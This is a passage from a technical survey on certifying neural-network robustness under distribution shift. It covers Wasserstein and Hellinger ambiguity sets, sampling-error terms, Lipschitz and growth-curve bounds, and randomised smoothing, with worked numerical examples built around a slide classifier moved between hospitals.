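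Take data spread uniformly over a cube of side 1 in $d$ dimensions, and measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. A transport plan from $P$ to $\hat P_n$ must carry every point of the cube to one of the $n$ sample points. The points within distance $s$ of a given sample point fill a cube of side at most $2s$, so at most a share $n(2s)^d$ of the mass has a sample point that close. The rest must travel further than $s$. Integrating over $s$ gives

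$$W_1(P,\hat P_n)\;\ge\;\frac12\cdot\frac{d}{d+1}\cdot n^{-1/d}.$$

This lower limit barely falls with $n$ when $d$ is large:

| Dimension $d$ | $n$ = 1,000 | $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.0038 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.4996 | 0.4993 |

The dimension in the last row is that of a 100 × 100 pixel greyscale image. A single image with every pixel mid-grey is already within 0.49995 of the uniform distribution, so a million samples approximate that distribution hardly better than this one image does.

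A radius proportional to $n^{-1/d}$ is also enough in more than two dimensions, provided that extreme values are rare. Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin proved this in 2015, and Kuhn and colleagues describe the rate as essentially optimal. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data. This factor is about a thousand for $d = 10$ and has 3,011 digits for the images.

Neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other, so the images are not uniform over the cube, and tissue slides probably occupy a region of much lower dimension. If they lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the same volume argument applies with $k$ in place of $d$. But even with $k = 10$ the radius would shrink very slowly, and the auditor would have to know $k$ to set the radius.

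### Bounding the loss instead of covering the distribution

Even if the ball doesn't contain $P$, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true risk as long as the ball contains some distribution whose expected loss is at least the true one. In the random images example, suppose the loss is the average brightness of an image and the adversary can move images outside the cube. The loss has Lipschitz constant 1 and keeps rising at that rate, so the worst-case risk over a first-order ball of radius ε is exactly the sample average plus ε.

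Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average can fall below the true mean. For $n$ independent losses between 0 and $M$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 images, $M = 1$ and 99% confidence, the added term is 0.0152, so a radius of that size is enough for this loss, even though $P$ lies about 33 times further away. Linear models benefit in the same way because their loss depends on the input only through the single number $\theta^\top x$. Kuhn and colleagues credit Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors with using this fact to get a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$.

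Blanchet, Kang and Murthy generalised the idea in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016). They asked how large the ball must be to contain at least one distribution for which the true best parameter is also optimal. If the parameter is a mean, for example, the ball needs a radius of only the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, because shifting every data point by that difference produces a distribution with the right mean. For a million of the random images, this radius is about 0.001, whereas the ball would need a radius of 0.4993 to reach $P$.

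The required radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the method yields a confidence region for the best parameter. But Gao (2020) points out in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the result holds only in the limit, as $n$ grows while the dimension stays fixed. It therefore doesn't establish whether a sample of 10,000 images is large enough.

Gao proves bounds for finite $n$ and general losses. The main assumption is a transportation-information inequality,

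$$W_p(Q,P)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}\qquad\text{for every } Q,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It means that nobody can move $P$ far in Wasserstein distance without reweighting it heavily. For $p = 1$ it holds when the tails of $P$ are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and for any distribution on a space of diameter $D$ it holds with $\tau = 2D^2$. For $p = 2$ it is a stronger condition.

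If we choose one loss, with Lipschitz constant $L$, before seeing the data, its true risk is then at most its sample average plus $L\sqrt{\tau t/n}$, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$. On the cube, $\tau$ is 2, so with 10,000 examples and 99% confidence the radius $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ is 0.030 in any dimension. This is twice the margin from Hoeffding's inequality for average brightness.

Training picks the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee must hold for all parameter values at once. Gao proves such a guarantee with a radius of order $\sqrt{q/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $q$ is the number of parameters, plus a remainder of order $1/n$ for first-order balls. The rate depends on the number of parameters rather than the dimension of the data. For a network with a million parameters, drawn from a set of diameter 1, and 10,000 examples, the formula gives a radius above 40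 on a cube where no two points are more than 1 apart, so the guarantee is vacuous. For some linear and kernel models, a finer measure of complexity removes the dependence on $q$.

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the remainder, so that the worst-case risk around the sample is itself an upper bound on the true risk. They use Wasserstein balls of order 2 and require the data space to be bounded and convex. The losses must be twice differentiable, with bounded and Lipschitz derivatives, and none may be almost flat across the data. The radius must be at least a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ and below about half of a critical radius, at which the adversary can move all the data to some model's worst points. Beyond the critical radius, the worst-case risk of such a model is its largest possible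 loss.

Their theorem also makes one ball pay for both sampling error and a later shift. If the ball around the sample has radius $s$, and $s_n$ is the part of order $1/\sqrt n$ needed for sampling error, the worst case over the ball bounds the expected loss under every $Q$ with

$$W_2(P,Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{s\,(s-s_n)}.$$

For $s = 0.1$ and $s_n = 0.02$, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 0.089 from the true distribution, so sampling error reduces the radius by only about a tenth. The theorem gives the order of $s_n$ but not its numerical value, so an auditor can't do this calculation for a real sample.

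The smoothness conditions rule out ReLU networks. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) drops them. It allows any continuous transport cost and any continuous loss on a bounded, closed data space, as long as the class of models isn't too rich. Lipschitz losses with a bounded set of parameters qualify. The radius is again of order $1/\sqrt n$, but it limits the average transport cost. When the cost is the squared distance, this radius corresponds to a distance of order $n^{-1/4}$, so the required ball is larger than the one in the earlier theorem. For 10,000 examples, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, while $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01.

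Le and Malick also state their constants, which are large and depend on $\lambda_{\text{low}}$, a lower bound on the dual multiplier in the duality formula. If the class contains a single model, its loss lies between 0 and 1, and both $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ and the critical radius equal 1, then at 99% confidence the minimum radius is about $199/\sqrt n$ and the theorem applies only to samples of more than 720,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives a useful bound for the same model with a few hundred examples. Le and Malick list the constants among their work's limitations. The theorem shows that the dimension of the data need not slow the rate, but it is not a practical way to choose a radius.

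Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, go further and define the ambiguity set by the losses themselves. Apart from a limit on the second moment, the set contains every $Q$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\eta\qquad\text{for all }\theta.$$

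The set contains $P$ if the sample averages of all the losses are accurate to within $\eta$. This requires an $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. The method needs only an inequality that bounds the estimation error for each fixed $\theta$, so it also works for heavy-tailed data, Markov chain data and samples with corrupted entries. Fang and colleagues call the guarantee dimension-free because its rate does not depend on the dimension, though the constants may still depend on the problem's structure.

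Such a set is well suited to sampling error but much less useful for certifying a move to hospital B. Knowing that B's distribution is in the set requires knowing that the loss there is at most $\eta$ above the sample average, which is what the certificate was meant to establish.

### A sampling term for a ball around the truth

Sinha and colleagues prove a guarantee of the second kind. Their ball of radius $r$ surrounds $P$, and the duality bound, computed on the training sample, estimates the worst case. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for all parameters θ, all radii $r$ and all prices $\gamma$ at once,

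$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma r+\frac1n\sum_i\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\Delta_n,$$

where $W_c$ is the least average transport cost and

$$\Delta_n=\gamma b_1\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}\int_0^1\sqrt{\ln N(Mu)}\,du+b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn}.$$

Here $M$ is the upper limit on the loss, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are numerical constants. The covering number $N(v)$ is the smallest number of models needed so that every model in the class has losses within $v$ of one of theirs on every input. It measures how many meaningfully different models training could have produced. With $q$ parameters, the first part of $\Delta_n$ grows like $\sqrt{q/n}$. For a network with 100,000 parameters and 60,000 training images, $\sqrt{q/n} = 1.3$ before multiplying by constants.

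Sinha and colleagues leave $\Delta_n$, the allowance for sampling error, out of their plots. They don't say why next to the plots, but elsewhere in the paper they concede that such bounds may be too large for security-critical applications because of the covering numbers and the dimension. They also never specify $b_1$ and $b_2$, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical value to plot.

If the test set is the reference distribution, the duality bound needs no sampling term, but it covers only shifts of those images and does not extend to the population they came from.

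### Hellinger balls and confidence limits on the loss

Weber and colleagues note that a Hellinger ball with a radius below 1 around a sample contains no continuous distribution. The sample has all its mass on $n$ points, which have probability zero under any continuous distribution, so the two are at distance 1 however large the sample is.

A Hellinger ball of reweighted samples can account for sampling error without containing $P$, as a Wasserstein ball can. It only has to contain a reweighted sample with the same expected loss as $P$. Kuhn and colleagues trace this idea to Art Owen's 1988 work on empirical likelihood. By the small-radius expansion $\mu + 2\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma$, a Hellinger radius of about 0.008 is enough for 10,000 examples at 99% confidence, though this is a large-sample approximation. A ball of this size accounts only for sampling error, not for any later shift in the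 distribution.

To certify against a later shift, Weber and colleagues keep the ball around $P$, so the sample only has to provide limits for the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper confidence limit for μ. An inequality by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil gives one for σ:

$$\sigma\;\le\;S_n+M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

where $S_n$ is the standard deviation in the sample. If each limit fails with probability at most δ/2, both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Within the permitted range of radii, the Hellinger bound rises with both μ and σ, so inserting the two upper limits gives a valid certificate. The dimension of the data does not appear anywhere.

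Suppose the slide classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 held-out slides, which it did not see in training. For error rates the mean determines the variance, so one confidence limit is enough. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.5 percentage points, and the error rate at hospital A is at most 6.5%. Inserting 6.5% into the two-angle formula with ρ = 0.1 gives

$$\big(\sqrt{0.065}\times 0.990+\sqrt{0.935}\times 0.141\big)^2\approx 15.1\%.$$

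If 5% were the exact error rate under $P$, the certificate would be 12.9%. Sampling error therefore adds 2.2 points, more than the 1.5 it added before the shift, because the worst-case shift makes errors more common, including any that the sample missed. The shift still accounts for most of the gap between 5% and 15.1%. An exact binomial confidence limit of 5.53% would be tighter than Hoeffding's and would give a certificate of 13.7%.

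A loss with many possible values needs both limits. For a loss uniform between 0 and 1, the bound at ρ = 0.1 is 0.587 with the true mean and variance. At 99% confidence, it rises to about 0.611 with 10,000 examples and about 0.663 with 1,000.

Weber and colleagues combine these steps into a single formula, but the printed version appears to be missing a term. At radius zero it reduces to the sample mean, which doesn't allow for the true mean being higher. Putting the two limits directly into the original bound, as in the calculations above, avoids this problem.

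These inequalities also require independent examples. If 10,000 image patches come from only 50 patients, the model's predictions on patches from the same patient will tend to be right or wrong together, and treating the patches as 10,000 independent draws would make the certificate too optimistic.

### One model or every model

The sampling term for the slide classifier is small because the auditor tests a single model on data that played no part in choosing it. For each of $K$ models to satisfy its confidence limit at the same time, the total probability of failure has to be divided among them. Hoeffding's term then becomes $\sqrt{\ln(K/\delta)/2n}$. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, it grows as follows:

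| Number of models covered | Added to the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points |
| $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ | 589 points |

The last row corresponds to a network with a million parameters, each taking one of two values. Real parameters vary continuously, so bounds for a whole class replace $K$ with a covering number, but the calculation is similar. These bounds have to allow for the possibility that training picked the one model in the class whose errors the sample missed. This is a risk on the training data, where a large network can reach zero error and still fail on new slides, but the model had no chance to adapt to held-out data.

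The table also shows that a modest amount of selection makes little difference. An auditor who compares 100 finished models on the same held-out slides and certifies the best one should use 2.1 points instead of 1.5. Repeatedly adjusting a model in response to its held-out score is harder to account for, because it is difficult to count the models that the process might have produced. Evaluating the final model on a set of slides not used earlier avoids this problem.

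Bounds that hold for a whole class of models are still useful in theory. They can show, before any model is trained, that minimising the worst-case loss on a training sample leads to a model with low true risk, whereas a held-out sample can only be used to assess a model that already exists.

Held-out data also give Wasserstein certificates a small sampling term. Fix a trained network and a price $\gamma$ in advance. The values $\varphi_\gamma(z_i)$ on the held-out examples are independent and lie between 0 and $M$, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence,

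$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma r+\frac1n\sum_i\varphi_\gamma(z_i)+0.0152\,M$$

for every radius $r$ at once. Trying 100 prices and keeping the best bound raises the last term to $0.0215\,M$. This replaces the covering-number term of Sinha and colleagues with a number that anyone can calculate. It still requires a valid upper bound on $\varphi_\gamma$ at each held-out example, which remains the hard part for most neural networks.

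## How are Wasserstein bounds made tighter for neural networks?

The Lipschitz bound on the worst-case risk, average loss plus $L\varepsilon$, holds for any valid Lipschitz constant $L$ of the loss. An easy way to get one for a neural network is to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant separately and multiply the bounds, but the result is usually far too large to be useful.

### Why multiplying the layers overshoots

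A neural network alternates multiplication by weight matrices $W_1, W_2, \dots$ with a simple function applied to each unit. One such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases the distance between two inputs. A matrix stretches distances by at most its operator norm, so the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is at most $\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots$.

A small network can compute $|x|$ as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of $|x|$ is 1. If we chain ten copies, the function and its Lipschitz constant stay the same, but the product grows to $2^{10}$ = 1,024. The product is too large because it allows for both units in each copy being active at once, when at most one is active for any input. If this output were the loss, with an average of 0.3, the bound at radius 0.01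 would be 10.54 using the product and 0.31 using the true Lipschitz constant.

Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks. Take a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units and one output, and let $v_i$ be unit $i$'s input weights multiplied by its output weight. Wherever the set of active units is fixed, the gradient is the sum of their $v_i$, so the Lipschitz constant (for Euclidean distance) is the length of the longest such sum. If the units' input weights are linearly independent, each of the $2^h$ possible sets of units is active at some input, which gives about $10^{30}$ sums for 100 units.

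### Smooth losses at small radii

Sinha and colleagues use the curvature of the loss instead of its Lipschitz constant. Their penalty $\gamma$ exceeds $L'/2$, where $L'$ bounds how fast the gradient of the loss can change, so gradient ascent can find the worst-case perturbation.

This condition also limits how far the adversary moves. At the peak $z$, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so $\nabla\ell(z) = 2\gamma(z-z_0)$. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

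$$\|z-z_0\| = \frac{\|\nabla\ell(z)\|}{2\gamma} \le \frac{L}{2\gamma} < \frac{L}{L'}.$$

No data point moves further than $L/L'$, so the certificate can be exact only when the average squared distance is below $(L/L')^2$. At larger radii it is still valid, but it rises linearly, with a slope of at least $L'/2$.

Suppose all the data are at 0 and the loss is $(1-\cos 10z)/2$, which varies between 0 and 1. Here $L$ is 5 and $L'$ is 50, so $\gamma$ must exceed 25. At such a price the adversary leaves the data at 0, and the bound is about $25r$:

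| Average squared distance $r$ | Curvature certificate | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.09 | 2.25 | 0.995 |

The certificate is close to the true worst case at small radii and vacuous from $r = 0.04$ onwards. At $r = 0.04$, the best transport penalty is 11.4, which would give the exact answer. But with that penalty, the adversary's objective has a local minimum at 0 and a peak on either side. Gradient ascent started at 0 stays there because the gradient is zero. It returns 0.45, which is not a valid upper bound because the true worst case is 0.71.

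For a deep network, a provable value of $L'$ usually also comes from multiplying bounds across layers, so it can be as inflated as the Lipschitz constant.

### Gradient formulas are estimates

There is a much cheaper calculation that uses only the gradient at each data point. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, apply it to image classifiers. Let $V(\delta)$ be the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of order $p > 1$ and radius $\delta$. Then

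$$V(\delta) = V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon+o(\delta),\qquad \Upsilon = \big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla\ell(Z)\|_*^{\,q}\big)^{1/q},\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q = 1.$$

For order 2 and Euclidean distance, $\Upsilon$ is the root-mean-square length of the gradient. In the earlier squared-loss example, with $\mathbb{E}_P[Z^2] = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the formula gives 1.40, and the true value is 1.44.

The formula is not a certificate because it leaves out the remainder $o(\delta)$. The remainder becomes negligible relative to $\delta$ as $\delta$ goes to zero, but nothing limits its size at any particular radius. In the cosine example, the gradient at 0 is zero, so the formula predicts no increase in the loss, while the worst case at $\delta = 0.2$ is 0.71. Bai and colleagues call their accuracy bounds certified, but also say they are only first-order accurate, so an engineer can't treat them as proved limits.

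A limit on curvature turns the estimate into a real bound. If the gradient changes by at most $L'$ per unit of movement, then

$$\ell(z') \le \ell(z)+\nabla\ell(z)\cdot(z'-z)+\tfrac12 L'\|z'-z\|^2.$$

Averaging this over a transport plan and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the middle term gives $V(\delta) \le V(0)+\delta\Upsilon+\tfrac12L'\delta^2$ for order 2. For the squared loss, this bound is exactly 1.44. For the cosine loss, it is $25\delta^2$, the same as the curvature certificate.

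### The exact slopes of a ReLU network

A ReLU network has kinks, so it has no finite $L'$, but between the kinks it is linear. Once we know which units are active, we can delete the others and multiply the remaining weights:

$$J_D = W_{H+1}D_HW_H\cdots D_1W_1.$$

Each $D_h$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit in layer $h$ and a 0 for every inactive one. Together these matrices form a mask, $D$. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, use the masks to bound the worst case over a first-order ball from both sides. (They later rewrote the paper. The results here are from its second version, of February 2026.)

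For cross-entropy loss and Euclidean distance, their upper bound uses

$$L = \sqrt2\,\max_D\|J_D\|,$$

where the maximum covers only masks that some input produces. The factor √2 is the largest rate at which cross-entropy can change with the network's class scores. Since the matrices are multiplied before taking the norm, the bound avoids the slack that comes from treating each layer separately.

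Their lower bound uses regions that extend to infinity. Suppose the adversary can travel forever in some direction without changing the mask, and the score of a wrong class gains on the score of the right class at a rate of $l$ per unit of distance. By moving a tiny share of one data point extremely far in that direction, it can then raise the average loss by nearly $l\varepsilon$. With $l$ now the largest such rate,

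$$\text{average loss}+l\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{worst case} \;\le\; \text{average loss}+L\varepsilon.$$

The two sides are equal if the steepest region extends forever in its steepest direction and the fastest-growing quantity there is the gap between a wrong class's score and the right class's score.

A network with one input and two classes shows how far apart the two bounds can be. Let $g(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, and let the class scores be $-g/2$ and $g/2$. The slope of $g$ is 0 for $x < 0$, 3 for $0 < x < 1$, and 1 for $x > 1$. Multiplying layer norms gives a constant of 5.1. The exact slopes give $L = 3$, but the steep region is only one unit long, so $l = 1$. If every data point is at 0 and belongs to the first class, the worst-case loss rises at a rate of 2.36 for ε up to 1, because the adversary does best by moving data from 0 to 1. If we remove the second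 hidden unit, the steep region never ends, and both bounds are 3.

Le and colleagues compare their bounds only on a network of about this size, with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units, where the upper and lower bounds meet. They concede that checking every mask is impractical for larger networks and suggest checking only the masks at the sample points. This gives a valid lower bound but not a certificate, because an unchecked mask might have a steeper slope.

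The lower bound also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so the true worst case for images may be below it. Le and colleagues state a similar pair of bounds for networks with smooth activations, but their lower bound is wrong in general. If a network's scores are bounded, its loss is bounded too, yet their lower bound keeps rising with ε. Their upper bound does not have this problem.

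For transformers, the bounds again multiply a factor for each step. In each block, an attention step and a feed-forward step add their outputs to their inputs, so a step with Lipschitz constant $a$ contributes a factor of $1+a$. If every factor were 3, twelve blocks would give $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion. The bound on the attention step also grows like the square root of the input size $n$, so for Euclidean distance the whole bound grows like $n^{H/2}$ in a model with $H$ blocks. Doubling the input size multiplies the whole bound by 64 for 12 blocks and by about $3\times10^{14}$ for 96. The model's actual sensitivity may grow much more slowly.

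Part of the gap between certificates and ordinary robustness tests is real, however, because the tests usually give each image its own budget. Le and colleagues also built an attack with an average budget, which estimates how much each image must change before its label changes and starts with the images that need the least. They tested it on a network trained to withstand attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 93.7% on unaltered images and 73.7% when a standard set of attacks could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. When 8/255 was instead the average budget across images, accuracy fell to 32.9%. No valid certificate for those images at that radius can guarantee more than 32.9%.

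Verification software offers a compromise between multiplying layer norms and checking every mask. A verifier calculates a range for each unit's input over some set of images and replaces the ReLU with linear inequalities. If a unit's input $s$ lies between −1 and 3, its output $t$ must satisfy $t \ge 0$, $t \ge s$ and $t \le \tfrac34(s+1)$. At $s = 0$ these inequalities allow an output of 0.75, where the ReLU gives 0. This slack builds up through the layers, but the final bound is valid.

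*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a verifier's slope bound by the Wasserstein radius to get a certificate. The theorem is false as stated, because it assumes covariate shift, where the probability of each label given the input stays the same. A tumour classifier that calls every slide healthy has slope 0, so the theorem would imply that its error rate cannot change. But if dark slides contain tumours more often than pale ones, a shift towards dark slides raises the error rate. The bound holds if each slide keeps its label when it moves. An infinite transport cost for changing labels ensures this, but the certificate then doesn't cover shifts that change the proportion of slides with tumours, because they are at infinite distance.

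### Growth curves instead of slopes

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can overstate the worst case, because the loss may be steepest in a region that has little relevance to the data. Le and colleagues give an example with a single data point at 2. The loss is $|x|$ between −1 and 1, and $\tfrac12|x|+\tfrac12$ elsewhere. The steepest slope is 1, but moving the point from 2 raises the loss by at most ½ per unit of distance, so the worst-case loss rises by only ε/2.

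Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, measures growth from the data points themselves. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest increase in loss that any data point can undergo by moving a distance of at most $t$, and let $C$ be the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below $\Delta$. Chu proves that, for a first-order ball around the sample,

$$\text{worst-case risk} \;\le\; \text{average loss}+C(\varepsilon).$$

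To see why, take a transport plan that moves each $Z$ to $Z'$ with an average distance of at most ε. Each move raises the loss by at most $C(d(Z,Z'))$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average, so the average increase is at most $C(\varepsilon)$.

For example, suppose the data are real numbers and the loss is $z^2/2$, capped at ½, which it reaches at $|z| = 1$. The Lipschitz constant is 1. If all the data are at 0, then $\Delta(t)$ is $t^2/2$ up to $t = 1$ and ½ after that. The lowest concave curve above it is $t/2$ up to $t = 1$ and flat after that. The adversary can reach this bound by moving a share ε of the data to 1. If we don't know where the data are, we must allow for the most damaging starting point, and the curve becomes $t-t^2/2$ up to $t = 1$.

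| Radius ε | Lipschitz bound | Growth curve, data anywhere | Growth curve, data at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Growth curves also work for losses that have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, the square root of the absolute error is infinitely steep at zero, but it grows by at most $\sqrt t$ over a distance $t$ when the error changes at the same rate as the input. At radius 0.01, the worst-case increase is therefore at most 0.1.

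A growth curve can also use a verifier's local results. Suppose the loss never exceeds 1, and a verifier proves that its slope is at most 3 within a distance of 0.5 of every data point. A move shorter than 0.5 raises the loss by at most 3 per unit of distance. A longer move raises it by at most 1 in total, which is less than 2 per unit. The bound is then the average loss plus 3ε, even if the network has slopes of 1,000 elsewhere.

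The main weakness of Chu's bound is that the most vulnerable data point determines the curve $\Delta(t)$ for all the others. Suppose a classifier makes no errors, 1% of the data lie 0.01 from its decision boundary and the rest lie 1 away. At a radius of 0.01, the adversary can move the vulnerable 1% and about another 1% across the boundary, so the worst-case error rate is about 2%. But $\Delta(t)$ is 1 at $t = 0.01$, so the certificate is 100%. The duality formula would give about 2%, because it calculates the adversary's gain separately for each data point.

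Computing $\Delta$ for a whole network is usually intractable, so Chu finds a concave growth curve for each layer and feeds the result into the next layer's curve. How much this tightens the bound depends on the type of layer. Linear layers, ReLUs and cross-entropy have straight growth curves, so the bound for a ReLU network is no tighter than the one given by the product of its layer norms.

Layers with bounded outputs do benefit from Chu's curve. For example, the rescaling step in layer normalisation, which most transformers use, divides a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers by $\sqrt{\|x\|^2/n+c}$, where $c$ is a small constant. With $n = 100$ and $c = 0.00001$, its Lipschitz constant is 316, so the Lipschitz bound allows outputs to differ by up to 316 when inputs differ by 1. Chu's curve gives 20, the greatest possible distance between two outputs. For an input change of 0.001, both bounds give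 0.32.

Chu tested the method on a small regression task, training a network with two hidden layers of 16 tanh units (a smooth activation with bounded output) to predict the travel time to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 random points on the road network. At radii up to 0.001, the new bound stayed below the Lipschitz bound, and during training it fluctuated less than the gradient estimate. The results are shown only in plots, and the use of tanh units favours the method.

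In the classification experiment, Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with adversarial examples and measured the difference between training and test accuracy. This difference did not grow sharply with the network's width or depth, though many theoretical bounds would predict that it does. The result is consistent with Chu's separate theory of generalisation, but the experiment did not test the certificate directly, so it doesn't show how close the worst-case bound is to the true worst case.

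### Randomising the input

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) provides a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the network. The procedure adds random noise to each image, or applies a random transformation, before the network classifies it. The network's answer may still change abruptly at a decision boundary, but the probability of a correct answer changes gradually with the original image.

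Let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if the network assigns the correct label $y$ to the image $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $S(x)$ be the distribution of randomised versions of $x$. The probability that the randomised classifier is right is

$$\bar h(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim S(x)}[h(x',y)].$$

Suppose that for some increasing concave function ψ, the total variation distance between $S(x_1)$ and $S(x_2)$ is at most $\psi(d(x_1,x_2))$. If changing a label has infinite cost, then for every $Q$ within a first-order Wasserstein distance of ε from $P$,

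$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[\bar h]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\bar h]\big| \;\le\; \psi(\varepsilon).$$

The proof starts with two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that have the same label. Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, its averages under $S(x_1)$ and $S(x_2)$ differ by at most the total variation distance, and so by at most $\psi(d(x_1,x_2))$. A transport plan with an average distance of at most ε then pairs the images of $P$ with those of $Q$. It never pairs images with different labels, because the distance between them is set to infinity. The difference in accuracy is therefore at most the average of $\psi(d)$ over the pairs. By Jensen's inequality, this is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

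For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and Euclidean distance between images,

$$\psi(\varepsilon) = \operatorname{erf}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big).$$

With σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, this is erf(0.088) = 0.0995, so the shift can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. For small shifts, ψ is about 0.4ε/σ, so the noise gives the classifier's accuracy a known Lipschitz constant, however steep the network is. The bound applies to accuracy itself, whereas the other methods here usually bound a training loss that only loosely tracks accuracy.

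More noise makes the guaranteed accuracy fall more slowly as the shift grows, but it also hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy when there is no shift. For shifts in pixel values, this is a poor trade-off. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise of 0.4 in each moves it a distance of about 22, more than 200 times the certified shift of 0.1. Spread evenly, a shift of 0.1 changes each number by 0.0018, which is less than half the gap between adjacent levels on the 256-level pixel scale.

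Kumar and colleagues get much more useful results by measuring distance in terms of a transformation. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest vector θ that turns one into the other, or infinity if no such vector exists. Applying $\theta_1$ and then $\theta_2$ has the same effect as applying $\theta_1+\theta_2$, so Gaussian noise in θ gives the same formula for ψ no matter how much the pixels change. Doubling the red values in every image moves each image a distance of at most 1, which lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points when the noise has standard deviation 10.

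Noise that strong often leaves one colour much brighter than the others. Kumar and colleagues also tried keeping one randomly chosen colour channel, rescaling it and discarding the other two. A colour shift then has no effect on what the network receives, so ψ is zero, and the certified accuracy was 87.1% at every radius. For hue rotations, rotating the hue by a random angle from the full circle gave a certified accuracy of 87.9% at every radius. Both guarantees hold at any radius because the randomisation removes the information that the shift would alter.

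These experiments used a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. At an accuracy of 87%, the allowance for sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points if the samples are independent. But the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so the samples must reuse images with fresh randomisation. With 10,000 independent samples, the allowance would be about 1 percentage point.

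In several plots, the certified accuracy under colour, hue, or brightness and saturation shifts was higher than the accuracy an ordinary network achieved under random shifts. For pixel changes, certified accuracy was far above the accuracy of an undefended network under an attack with an average budget. Certifying the average also requires only one noisy copy of each image, while earlier smoothing methods that certify each prediction separately need many.

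The theorem works in both directions, and Kumar and colleagues use this to study "unlearnable" data, which are images altered slightly so that a network trained on them performs badly on clean images. If the alterations move images by at most ε on average, the randomised classifier's accuracy on clean images is at least its accuracy on altered ones minus $\psi(\varepsilon)$. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the two accuracies stayed close even for large alterations, but the noise reduced both substantially.

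The transformation-based guarantees apply only to shifts that the chosen formula describes exactly. If hospital B's scanner changed only the balance of red, green and blue, the colour-shift certificate could cover it. If the scanner also blurred the slides slightly, no value of θ would turn a slide from hospital A into one from hospital B, so the distance would be infinite. Kumar and colleagues leave changes such as weather and facial expressions to future work, because simple distances may not describe them well.

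## What have Hellinger bounds certified, and how does knowing the kind of shift tighten them?

Because the Hellinger bound treats the model as a black box, Weber and colleagues could certify much larger networks than earlier methods could handle.

### Certificates for large models

Their experiments cover both images and text:

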